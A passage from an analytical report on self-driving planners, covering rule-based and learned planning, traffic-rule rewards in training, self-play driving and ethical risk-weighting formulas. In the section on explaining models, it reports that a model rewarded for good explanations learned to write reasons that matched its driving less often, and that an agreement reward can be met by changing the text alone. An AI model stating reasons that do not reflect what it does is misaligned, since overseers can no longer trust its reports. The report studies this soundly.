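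Writing a rule for each sign didn't guarantee compliance. The planners with written constraints complied in 94% to 98% of episodes, even though the simulator gave them the exact sign that applied, which a real car would have to detect. Most of their failures came from crashing or getting stuck before the destination. The benchmark mostly tests one rule at a time, so it can't show how a planner would handle a conflict like the one between Waymo's two requirements at a school bus.

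### Marking schemes and simulated traffic

PDM-Closed chooses trajectories with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own metric, an advantage that a car on the street never gets. Several hybrids borrow that function. Look's planners used their own cost functions and still came within three points of PDM-Closed on Val14, which suggests that the resemblance isn't the main reason rule-based planners do well. However, Look had tuned those functions against nuPlan's official score on a small set of training scenes.

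The ranking of planners can depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Vehicles replayed from recordings ignore the car being tested and may drive into it. NuPlan's reacting vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule-based model of car-following, and stick to the lane centre, which Dauner and colleagues call unrealistically passive. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with vehicles controlled by a learned model of human traffic, which sometimes edge around each other. On the Test14-Hard benchmark, this change lowered the score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, from 75.2 to 67.3. PlanTF, which learned to plan by imitation, rose from 60.3 to 73.4 and overtook it.

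On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed still scored higher, 90.6 to 85.0. The learned traffic may favour imitation planners, since both copy human driving. Still, if a ranking depends on how the other cars behave, a company can't use it to tell which planner would do better in a particular city.

The tests show that hand-written planners can compete outside a few prepared situations, and that learned planners don't necessarily fail once their choices affect what happens next. Look's experiment shows that researchers can sometimes trace a crash to the planner by replacing only that part. Repeating it with stronger end-to-end models, and with the simulator's true positions in place of UniAD's perception, would show how often perception causes the crashes.

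These tests can't settle which approach is safer on public roads. The 1,118 scenarios in Val14 add up to less than five hours of driving. If a planner completed them all without a crash, we could conclude from the rule of three only that it probably crashes less than once per 370 or so scenarios, or once per hour and a half of driving.

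## Training a driving model to follow traffic rules

Developers can use a written rule without running it as code in the car. They can use it only during training, to score what a model does, or give it to the model as text. Either way, people can still read and edit the rule, but whether the car follows it depends on what the model has learned.

### Three Highway Code rules in a reward

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used written rules to train a small vision-language-action model. The model receives a front-camera image, a text description of the car's speed and other readings, and a navigation instruction such as "turn left". It outputs a throttle setting, a steering setting and a written explanation.

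The researchers turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three checks:

- Speed: the car must stay within the lowest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility.
- Following distance: the gap must be at least a base stopping distance multiplied by a factor for the conditions.
- Priority: the car must start to slow when someone else has priority, such as a pedestrian on a zebra crossing or one waiting to cross a road the car is turning into.

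These checks are cruder than the temporal-logic formulas for German motorways, but readers can dispute them in the same way. For example, the distance check uses only the largest factor that applies. With a base distance of 20 m, a factor of 2 for a wet road and a factor of 1.5 for heavy traffic, the car needs 40 m, not the 60 m that both factors together would give. A reader who thinks the two dangers add up can point to the line that ignores one.

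A second vision-language model, which stays unchanged during training, answers yes-or-no questions about the image, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting. A logic program uses these answers to work out which checks apply. For each action the driving model might take, a simple formula for the car's motion predicts its position and speed a moment later, and the checks are applied to this prediction.

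### Two training stages

In the first stage, imitation learning, a hand-written program drove around the simulator CARLA. The model learned from about 20,000 images to copy the program's throttle and steering, along with an automatically written explanation of each action.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which each action earns this reward:

R = (1/n) Σ s + 0.05 × (p/n) − ‖a − a\*‖²

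Here n is the number of rules that apply to the scene, and s is +1 for each rule the action satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. The middle term is a small bonus for the rules satisfied, where p is their number. The last term is the imitation penalty, which is the squared difference between the model's throttle and steering, a, and those of the program it copied, a\*.

The penalty keeps the model from learning strange driving that happens to pass three checks, but it can also outweigh the reward for obeying a rule. If one rule applies, obeying it adds 2.05 to the reward. Throttle runs from 0 to 1, so releasing it completely where the program used full throttle incurs a penalty of 1, and the model still scores higher by obeying. If three rules apply and the action already satisfies two, obeying the third adds only 0.68, so the model scores higher by copying the program's full throttle.

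### Learning from four sampled actions

The researchers compared three versions of a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each image, the training software samples four actions at random around the model's own choice and scores them all. It then compares each reward with the group's average:

A = (R − mean of the four rewards) / (standard deviation of the four rewards)

Training makes actions with a positive A more likely and actions with a negative A less likely.

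Suppose a pedestrian has priority, no other rule applies, and the imitation penalty is the same for all four actions. If two actions slow the car and two don't, A is +1 for those that slow it and −1 for the others, so training reinforces slowing. If only one slows the car, A is +1.7 for that action and −0.6 for each of the others. But if none slows the car, all four rewards equal the average, so A is zero and the rule provides no training signal.

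In practice, the imitation penalty will differ slightly between the four actions. When none of them obeys the rule, their rewards differ only in this penalty, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the differences. Training then pushes the model towards the program's action, even if that action broke the rule. A version called Dr. GRPO skips the division, which may partly explain why it did best in this study.

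The chance of a useful signal therefore depends on how often the model already obeys the rule by accident.

| Chance that one sampled action obeys | Chance that a group of four contains both kinds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

The model also gets few chances to learn in rare situations. Suppose there are 16,000 training images, training passes over them 15 times, and a situation appears in one image in 10,000. The model then samples 24 groups of four actions for that situation. If it obeys the rule 1% of the time, only about one of those groups will contain an action that follows the rule. Sampling 64 actions per group would raise the chance that a group contains such an action to 47%, but sampling would take sixteen times as much computation.

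The car could easily discover Dagda and colleagues' priority rule through random changes in its driving, because it only had to begin slowing, and a small change in throttle can do that. Random changes are very unlikely to produce a manoeuvre with several coordinated steps, such as pulling half onto the pavement to let an ambulance through, so developers would have to demonstrate it first. But a coded rule works the first time the situation arises, as long as the perception system recognises it.

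### What the model learned

With Dr. GRPO, the model passed 97.6% of the checks, up from 92.9%. The paper also scores each rule, and these scores translate into the following shares of the test images where the rule applied.

| Rule | Obeyed after imitation | Obeyed after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Priority | 0% | 100% |

After training by imitation alone, the model passed 92.9% of all checks but never gave way when it should have. Priority situations were too rare in the test to affect the average much.

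The model had copied a driver that often broke these rules, and Dagda and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations did not always comply. Tesla has the same difficulty with people who roll through stop signs, but the driver copied here was a program whose written rules lacked the necessary ones. On icy roads, the model obeyed the speed rule in only 43.6% of cases. Reinforcement learning completely fixed this problem.

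Following distance hardly improved. The researchers suggest that it depends too much on what other vehicles do for the model to learn it well from this kind of feedback.

They also retrained the model, leaving one rule out of the reward each time. The violation rates from these runs seem to use a different base from the shares above, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Rules in the reward | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
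|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| No priority rule | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| No speed rule | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| No distance rule | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

The paper concludes that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. That fits the distance column but not the priority column, where removing the speed rule made the car almost as unreliable at giving way as removing the priority rule did. Removing the speed rule also had almost no effect on speeding. All three rules reward slowing down, so the model may have learned to give way partly from the speed and distance rules.

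Every version in the table used at least one of the three rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from extra imitation training. The model's imitation also improved during the second stage, when its average throttle error, on a scale from 0 to 100%, fell from 47% to 19%.

### A test in which the car never moved

The evaluation was offline. The model predicted its next five actions for each of about 3,600 recorded images and never drove. In the nuPlan comparison, tests like this ranked planners in nearly the opposite order from tests in which the planners drove.

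An offline test is especially likely to overrate a cautious model. When driving straight, the Dr. GRPO version braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two versions, and accelerated in only 4%, compared with about 10%. The reward has no term for reaching a destination. On a road, that much braking might annoy the drivers behind or leave the car stuck, but a test on still images can't measure either.

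The same vision-language model supplied the facts for both the reward and the test. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, the priority check doesn't apply, and driving on doesn't count as a violation. So the result of no priority violations covers only the pedestrians the model detected.

The study is decent evidence that a model can learn something from a written rule that its demonstrations lacked, but much weaker evidence about how the car would behave in traffic.

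### Driving learned without human examples

Apple researchers trained a driving model without demonstrations. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which one small neural network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on each map. The network learned by interacting with copies of itself. It drove 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine. This cost under $8,000, at the paper's price of less than $5 per million km.

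People still wrote the reward function, whose nine terms include rewards for reaching waypoints and keeping to the lane, and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements, reversing, and crossing a stop line at a red light.

The trained network beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks, including nuPlan and CARLA, without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The researchers examined each one and attributed them to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. But nuPlan does not count red-light violations, so a good score there does not show that the network obeys signals. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle.

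In a long simulation, the network averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is biased in the network's favour, because it received the positions of nearby road users directly and every other driver was a copy of it with settings that prioritised safety.

The GIGAFLOW driving network was trained without human driving data, so it couldn't copy people's rolling stops. Its behaviour came from the reward and the simulated traffic. This complicates the idea, common in arguments about Tesla, that a learned driving model must get its behaviour from people.

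### Changing the weights, and waiting at red lights

During training, each simulated driver got its own random weights for the terms of the reward. The network received the weights of the driver it was controlling but not those of the others. It therefore learned a range of driving styles, and engineers can choose one after training by setting the weights, without retraining. For example, lowering the weight on red lights makes the car more likely to run them.

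Adjusting the weights is an unusually easy way to change a learned rule, but it has limits. When Sisask and colleagues trained a similar system, drivers with a very low weight on leaving the road left it more often. Raising the weight above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. The weights also affect only behaviour that had a term in the reward during training.

The red-light penalty shows how a rule's effect can also depend on the simulator. Later rewards count slightly less, so waiting lowers the value of reaching the destination. Suppose reaching it is worth 1, each step of 0.3 seconds reduces that by 1%, and the penalty for crossing on red is 0.5. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the value by 0.28, which is less than the penalty, so the driver waits. Waiting a minute reduces it by 0.87, so the driver does better by running the light.

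Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training. The trained network also waited at much longer lights, which they attribute to it reacting only to the present scene. Its obedience to red lights therefore depended on a limit that can't be seen from the reward alone.

A driving model only partly learns traffic rules that its reward leaves out. Sisask and colleagues did not reward their model for stopping at stop signs, then reviewed recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, no other vehicle was present or relevant. In another 24%, the car stopped for another road user, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The model had mostly learned to avoid the collisions that stop signs are meant to prevent, but it had not learned to stop at the signs.

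The results were similar at pedestrian crossings. When a pedestrian was walking across, the car gave way in 85% of 64 scenarios, but usually by driving over the crossing just behind them. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, it stopped 39% of the time. The car rarely hit anyone, but a driving examiner would probably fail it for both behaviours.

### Models that explain their driving

The reasoning that a vision-language-action model writes out may not show whether it is following a rule. If the model writes that it is stopping for a stop sign and then stops, something other than the rule may have caused it to stop.

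NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is the most useful source on this because it measures how often a model's written plan matches its driving. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence or two about what it will do and why, and then produces a trajectory for about the next six seconds. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", works out the intended actions from the text, and compares the two. Both speed and steering must match. Text that the software can't interpret counts as a mismatch.

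The researchers tried adding different rewards after imitation learning. Another AI model graded the explanations from 0 to 5.

| Training | Explanation grade | Words match driving | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Rewards for explanations and agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| The same, with a safety reward | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

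When the researchers rewarded only the explanations, the explanations improved a lot but matched the driving less often. A model can evidently learn to write better reasons without learning to act on them. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving as well raised the match to 85% of cases. Close encounters became slightly more common with this change, and fell sharply only when the researchers penalised unsafe trajectories directly.

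The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in June 2026 (Awan, 2026, *Nvidia launches Alpamayo 2 Super for reasoning-based autonomous driving*). It has 34 billion parameters and can use seven cameras. NVIDIA reports a closed-loop score of 1.50 on 913 reconstructed scenes, compared with 1.37 for a smaller predecessor, but the margins of error overlap. NVIDIA suggests checking whether the model's trajectory matches its stated intention, but its post on the model gives no figure for how often the two match. Developers are meant to use the model to train smaller ones that run in cars, and they would have to measure this agreement again for each one.

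### Why a correct explanation is not enough

Even perfect agreement between a model's explanation and its driving wouldn't show that a rule caused the action. Suppose a self-driving car follows another car to a stop sign. The car ahead stops, and the model writes "stopping for the stop sign" and plans a stop. The explanation matches both the scene and the driving, but the model may have stopped only because of the car in front. At the same junction with nobody ahead, it might write the same sentence and roll through.

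The training data can't resolve this either. For *Alpamayo-R1*, people and AI models such as GPT-5 wrote the explanations after watching recordings that included what the car did next. The labelling rules allowed only causes visible before the decision, which prevents some obvious mistakes. But nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so the labels record only an observer's interpretation.

The reward for agreement has a similar weakness, because the model can earn it by changing either its driving or its text to match the other. The part of the model that produces the trajectory receives the images and the car's motion as well as the text, so its output need not depend on the text. LAD, the language-model planner that Ghosh and colleagues built, produces a valid trajectory whether or not it writes any text first.

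A better test is to change one thing and see whether the driving changes. Researchers could remove only the stop sign from the images, or replace "stop" with "continue" in the model's reasoning before it plans. Two experiments on other planners took the first approach, which doesn't require the planner to produce any text. Hiding stop lines from Sisask and colleagues' model barely changed how it yielded. Hiding the identity of signs from the retrained planner in TrafficSignBench made it fail most scenarios, so that planner was clearly using the signs.

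### Giving the model the law as text

Developers can also leave the rule out of training and have software look it up while the car drives. The software describes the scene, retrieves the traffic laws that match, and adds their text to the model's input. This would suit a car that crosses borders, because the software could swap one country's laws for another's without retraining the model. Text-trained models can already advise a car in unusual scenes, as Waymo's vision-language model does by passing hints to the driving model.

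This approach depends on retrieving the right laws. The system that Jian and colleagues built for Chinese traffic law found 96% of the labels that determine which laws apply. If a situation depends on three labels and the errors are independent, the system would find all three 88% of the time. It also proposed wrong labels, so the model would receive some laws that don't apply.

The model then has to act on the retrieved text, and the *Alpamayo-R1* results are discouraging. That model's trajectories contradicted its own text in 15% of cases, even after training specifically to prevent this, so a retrieved passage of law may not control them any better. Retrieval seems more useful for selecting the rules for an output check to enforce, because the check can reject a trajectory that breaks them.

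### A trained-in rule and a coded one

If a regulator increases the required following distance by a quarter, an engineer can update a coded check by changing one number. When the rule has been trained into the model, the engineer has to change that number in the reward and then train the model again. Retraining may not take much computing power, as Dagda and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the new distance. Their model broke the original distance rule in about 10% of relevant images after 15 passes through the data.

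Side effects are harder to predict after retraining a model than after changing a coded rule. Stanford's team shortened Junior's merging distances and found that the new distances were too short for faster traffic, but the engineers could trace the mistake to the numbers they had changed. When Dagda and colleagues removed a speed rule, their model stopped giving way reliably, and nothing in the rules explained why.

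Retraining a driving model requires more testing than changing one coded rule, because retraining might alter any of the car's behaviour. After changing a rule, engineers can concentrate on the situations where it applies and the rules it may conflict with. Suppose a company has 200 rules, the number nuTonomy expected to need, and wants 95% confidence that the car breaks each one less than once in 1,000 encounters. It would need 3,000 encounters per rule without a violation, or 600,000 in all, for every new version of the model. Most of these would have to take place in simulation.

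Developers can measure how often a trained model follows a traffic rule, but they can't guarantee that it always will. However, the model can learn to slow down early and smoothly for a crossing, whereas an explicit rule check might let the car approach at full speed and then brake hard. The trained model can also respond to cues that nobody wrote into the rule, such as a gap in a row of parked cars.

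Developers can train a model to follow traffic rules and also check its output against them. The code that scored four sampled actions in training could also check the model's chosen action on the road. In Dagda and colleagues' test, the model failed 7.1% of checks before reinforcement learning and 2.4% afterwards, so an output check would have had about a third as many failures to catch after training. Similarly, PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, trains its planner by self-play and uses a separate safety layer to check the planner's trajectories for collisions and breaches of other basic limits before the lorry follows one.

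## An algorithm with explicit ethical constraints

A car can obey every traffic rule and still expose one person to more danger than another. If it drives between a cyclist and a lorry, for example, moving half a metre towards the lorry makes the cyclist safer and the passenger less safe. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have written a planner that makes such choices with a formula anyone can read and change. Many end-to-end models don't supply all the information the formula needs, and critics disagree about whether it addresses the right ethical question.

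### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

Debates about the ethics of self-driving cars often start with the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later imagined a bystander who could divert the trolley with a switch, and another who could stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man, although each would kill one person to save five. Hölzer (2025) notes in *Enter Technico* that philosophers still disagree about why. Thomson eventually gave up the view that the bystander may divert the trolley.

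Participants in the Moral Machine, an online survey whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2018, chose which passengers or pedestrians a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions, according to the science news service Scimex. Participants generally preferred to save more lives, to save the young, and to save humans over animals.

These preferences are not yet a driving rule. Participants chose between known victims, whereas a car has only estimates of who might get hurt. Li and Okhrin (2025) point out in *Learning to Drive Ethically* that preferences also vary widely between cultures. In *Comment on Awad et al., The Moral Machine Experiment, Nature 562*, Nagler and Helbing (2018) object that favouring any group would weaken the incentive to reduce risk for everyone.

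Even if everyone agreed, a survey would show only what people think, which may differ from what is right. Roff (2018) makes this argument in *The folly of trolleys*, and Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) reject the survey as a guide to policy in a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer reviews, think policymakers should still consider public opinion alongside moral theory. That seems reasonable where theory gives no agreed answer, but engineers would still have to turn public opinion into something a planner can apply to uncertain events.

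Unlike a trolley, a car also has no track to follow if nobody acts. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) explains that a planner calculates many trajectories and has to choose one. Hölzer would have regulators set a default of braking without swerving. Braking is a sensible first response to an emergency, but that default doesn't determine how much room to leave a cyclist on an ordinary drive.

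### How the Munich planner measures risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat dilemmas as an extreme case of everyday risk. At each step, their planner generates a set of possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one puts on every road user it has detected. The risk to a person is:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do to that person, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2% chance of a collision with harm 0.8 is a risk of 0.016. Both numbers change along a trajectory, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H.

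The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The ethical formula that people wrote therefore relies on a learned model for one of its main inputs.

Harm depends largely on how much the collision would change the person's speed. For road user A colliding with B, that change is:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

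Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg and are moving at 5 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s, so the collision does far more harm to the cyclist.

The planner converts the change in speed into harm with an S-shaped curve:

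H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, using the probability of a serious injury. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. They fitted separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The formula has no term for property damage, or for age or sex, which Germany's ethical rules for automated driving also exclude.

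### The cost function

The planner combines everyone's risks into a single cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk to all road users. Minimising it is the utilitarian part of the formula.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, so unequal plans cost more.
- J_M is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
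- J_R reduces how much the planner counts risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

Each w is a weight that someone has to choose. In normal driving, the planner adds costs for discomfort and slow progress, then picks the trajectory with the lowest total.

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) uses the example of a car between a lorry and a cyclist to show how a planner shifts risk. Suppose plan A keeps the car closer to the cyclist and plan B keeps it closer to the lorry. The risks below are invented and exclude the lorry driver, whom a car is unlikely to hurt.

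| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Total risk | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.0085 | 0.0095 |
| Difference in risk (J_E) | 0.015 | 0.001 |

Plan A has the lowest total risk. Plan B does more to protect the worst-off person, the cyclist, whose risk falls from 0.016 to 0.010. Using only the average and the difference, the two costs are:

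Plan A: 0.0085 w_B + 0.015 w_E

Plan B: 0.0095 w_B + 0.001 w_E

The algorithm chooses plan A only if w_B is more than 14 times w_E. Equal weights favour plan B by a wide margin, so choosing equal weights is as much an ethical decision as choosing any others.

The formula has the advantage of making this choice explicit. A passenger who objects to plan B can find the weight that led to it and argue for a different one. A network trained on human driving also places the car somewhere between the cyclist and the lorry. Elluswamy says that such networks learn human values from drivers, but nobody can look up how much risk the network would impose on a cyclist to protect its passenger.

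### Choices that are harder to see

Some of the formula's ethical choices are less obvious than the weights. The worst-harm term, J_M, ignores probability, so it doesn't always protect the person at greatest risk. Suppose the cyclist's risk of 0.016 under plan A is a 4% chance of harm 0.4. Under plan B, the car is slightly faster and the possible harm is greater, so the risk of 0.010 is a 2% chance of harm 0.5. If the passenger's possible harm is lower than the cyclist's under both plans, J_M favours plan A, even though the cyclist's risk is lower under plan B.

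The exponent γ then decides the outcome, though few people reading the formula would guess that it could matter more than a weight. When the weights are equal and γ is 1, the two harms of 0.4 and 0.5 are much larger than the other terms, and the planner chooses A. When γ is 10, they shrink to about 0.0001 and 0.001, and it chooses B.

The responsibility term also favours plan A if the cyclist caused the danger by breaking a traffic rule. If the planner assigns the cyclist a responsibility of 0.5, it counts only half of the cyclist's risk in the average. Plan A then averages 0.0045 and plan B 0.007, and the planner chooses plan A once w_B is about six times w_E, instead of 14 times. Geisslinger and colleagues keep responsibility below 1 because the average would otherwise ignore that person's safety. They also acknowledge that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who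 runs into the road to escape an attacker.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues report a published objection that the Munich planner takes some of its principles out of context, and that the principles may directly oppose each other. The worst-harm term, for example, derives from John Rawls's theory of justice, which concerns the basic institutions of a society, not driving decisions. The principles do also conflict, as plans A and B show. Using only one principle would avoid the conflict, but it would ignore something important, because most people care about both total risk and fairness.

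### The cap on acceptable risk

The fifth principle in the Munich planner is a maximum acceptable risk. If the maximum were 0.015 and plan B stayed below it, the planner could not choose plan A, whatever the weights. In the cost function, by contrast, a large enough gain for one person can always make up for a loss to another.

The cap applies only when the planner has an acceptable alternative. If the cap were 0.005, both plans would exceed it, and the planner would choose the one with the lower risk cost, regardless of comfort or progress. Engineers can therefore guarantee that the car won't choose a plan it estimates to be above the cap when it has one it estimates to be below, but they can't guarantee that the danger stays below the cap.

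With a risk cap of zero, the car would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the cap's value open and say society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. In their example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap, so the car stays behind.

### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. All the ethical weights were equal.

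Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical version put its own passengers at about the same risk as the selfish version did. It put other road users at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists, although these two groups still had more than their share because a collision hurts them more. The paper shows these differences in charts but doesn't state their size.

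The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish versions, and there were too few crashes to compare the two reliably. The other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. The results show that the formula shifts estimated risk as intended, but not that it would prevent injuries on a real road.

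Geisslinger later surveyed people to find out which weights they prefer. This is a return to opinion polling, but respondents were at least asked about dividing risk, which is what the planner has to do. Roff's objection that a preference may be wrong still applies.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Munich planner for estimating everyone's risk only from the car's point of view. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in front, it may calculate a low risk because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout, but the other driver has had no chance to predict the manoeuvre.

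Their own planner therefore estimates how well others can predict the car. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared minimising the car's own risk with minimising the average of its risk and other people's. Minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At a T-junction, for example, the car waited for an approaching vehicle instead of turning in front of it.

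Considering only other people's risk worked worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the average did. These percentages are the planner's own risk estimates, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car. The researchers also had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers were, because models that predict this are still at an early stage. The study gives a good reason to include other people's view of the road, but it doesn't show that a car can estimate that view reliably.

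### What the method needs from a learned model

An ethical planner like the one from Munich needs separate data on each road user, along with collision probabilities, harm estimates and several trajectories to choose from. An error in any of these can change the decision. If perception misses the cyclist in the example, plan A appears to have a risk of 0.001 and plan B a risk of 0.009. Minimising the average risk then selects plan A, which takes the car closer to the undetected cyclist.

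A network that outputs only the next steering and acceleration commands doesn't provide any of this directly. If an end-to-end model still outputs detections and predictions when it runs in the car, engineers could use them to estimate risk. They would need to test the probabilities, because a model can choose good trajectories even when its estimates of collision risk are badly wrong.

Harm is probably the easiest part to add, since separate code can calculate it from the type, mass and speed of each road user. Getting useful alternatives is harder, because a model trained to copy drivers might produce 20 trajectories that all pass about half a metre from a cyclist. Ethical scoring could identify the best of the 20, but waiting behind the cyclist wouldn't be among them unless other software added that option.

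With those parts in place, ethical scoring would work much like an output check. The learned model would propose trajectories, and separate software would estimate the risk to each person, reject any trajectories that exceeded the risk cap and rank the rest. Engineers could change the weights without retraining the model. As with other output checks, the scoring software would miss the same things as the model if it relied on the same perception.

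*RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for part of this job. It scores an end-to-end model's candidate plans across several possible futures and takes the worst outcomes into account as well as the average. Suppose one plan scores 90 in every future, while another scores 95 in 19 futures and zero in the twentieth. The second has a slightly higher average, 90.25, but a one-in-20 chance of disaster, so considering the worst outcomes would favour the first.

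To apply the Munich principles, the software would have to calculate a separate risk for each person in each possible future, because a score for overall danger doesn't show who bears it.

Human ratings are another way to rank candidate plans. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo data set of rare driving situations, includes three candidate trajectories for a scene, which people rated from 0 to 10 on five dimensions. A model could learn to predict these ratings. But the ratings alone don't show how much danger to a cyclist people would accept to protect a passenger, so nobody could adjust that trade-off separately.

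### Ethical costs during training

Li and Okhrin used the Munich formula to train a driver instead of scoring its plans. Their model learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo. The ordinary reward covered speed, progress, comfort and collisions. The researchers added a limit on ethical cost, which combined the average risk, the difference in risk and the worst harm:

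maximise J(θ) subject to D(θ) ≤ η

J is the expected reward, D is the expected total ethical cost, and η is the limit on D. When D exceeded η, the training software increased the penalty for ethical cost. Dangerous moments were rare, so the software also replayed them to the model more often.

The researchers tested the model on 75 new scenes. The table compares its results under the strictest limit with those of a simpler model that had no ethical cost.

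| Cost used in training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| The car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Much of the apparent benefit of the ethical cost, a reduction of more than 80% in risk to others, comes from considering risk at all. Training the model to protect only its own car also made others safer, because avoiding a collision protects everyone involved. The remaining difference, between 0.099 and 0.071, is small compared with the variation between scenes.

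The result also depended on the training method. When the researchers removed the model's memory of earlier moments, the version trained on everyone's risk put more risk on others than the selfish version did (0.213 compared with 0.158). A model trained with a written ethical cost can therefore behave worse than one trained with a selfish cost if it learns the ethical cost badly.

In one scene, the full ethical model stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the model with no ethical cost tried to overtake. This result is encouraging, but the simulator gave the models reliable information about nearby road users.

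### Learning ethics from human ratings

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model ethics without relying mainly on a written formula. They wrote 200 scenarios with an unavoidable collision, in which the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two student raters compared pairs of outcomes and picked the one they considered more ethical. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices and used its scores to train the driving model.

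The driving model chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When it was trained directly on a written reward, without the ratings, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

The paper concludes that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties, and that the model faithfully learned this preference. The evidence for this is weak. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, but the model trained on ratings never chose it, although it did swerve right. A preference for self-sacrifice wouldn't explain why the model avoided only one direction, but a poorly trained reward model would, and the paper reports that the reward model had fitted noise in the ratings.

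Always swerving left would have matched the casualty rule 50% of the time across the full set. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to learn from two raters than of what people value. It also illustrates Roff's warning about training a car on dilemmas: "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

### Gerdes and the duties of ordinary drivers

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, thinks a car shouldn't weigh one person's injuries against another's. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes work with Ford based on the social contract between road users, as traffic law and court decisions define it. Drivers owe everyone a duty of care. They must follow traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision, and they must not endanger someone else to avoid one.

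For example, a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If another car is coming, the self-driving car should do everything else it can to avoid the cyclist but mustn't swerve into that car. Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules should be able to travel without becoming part of someone else's emergency. He also doubts that software could predict injuries well enough in the last second before a crash to justify hitting one person to save another.

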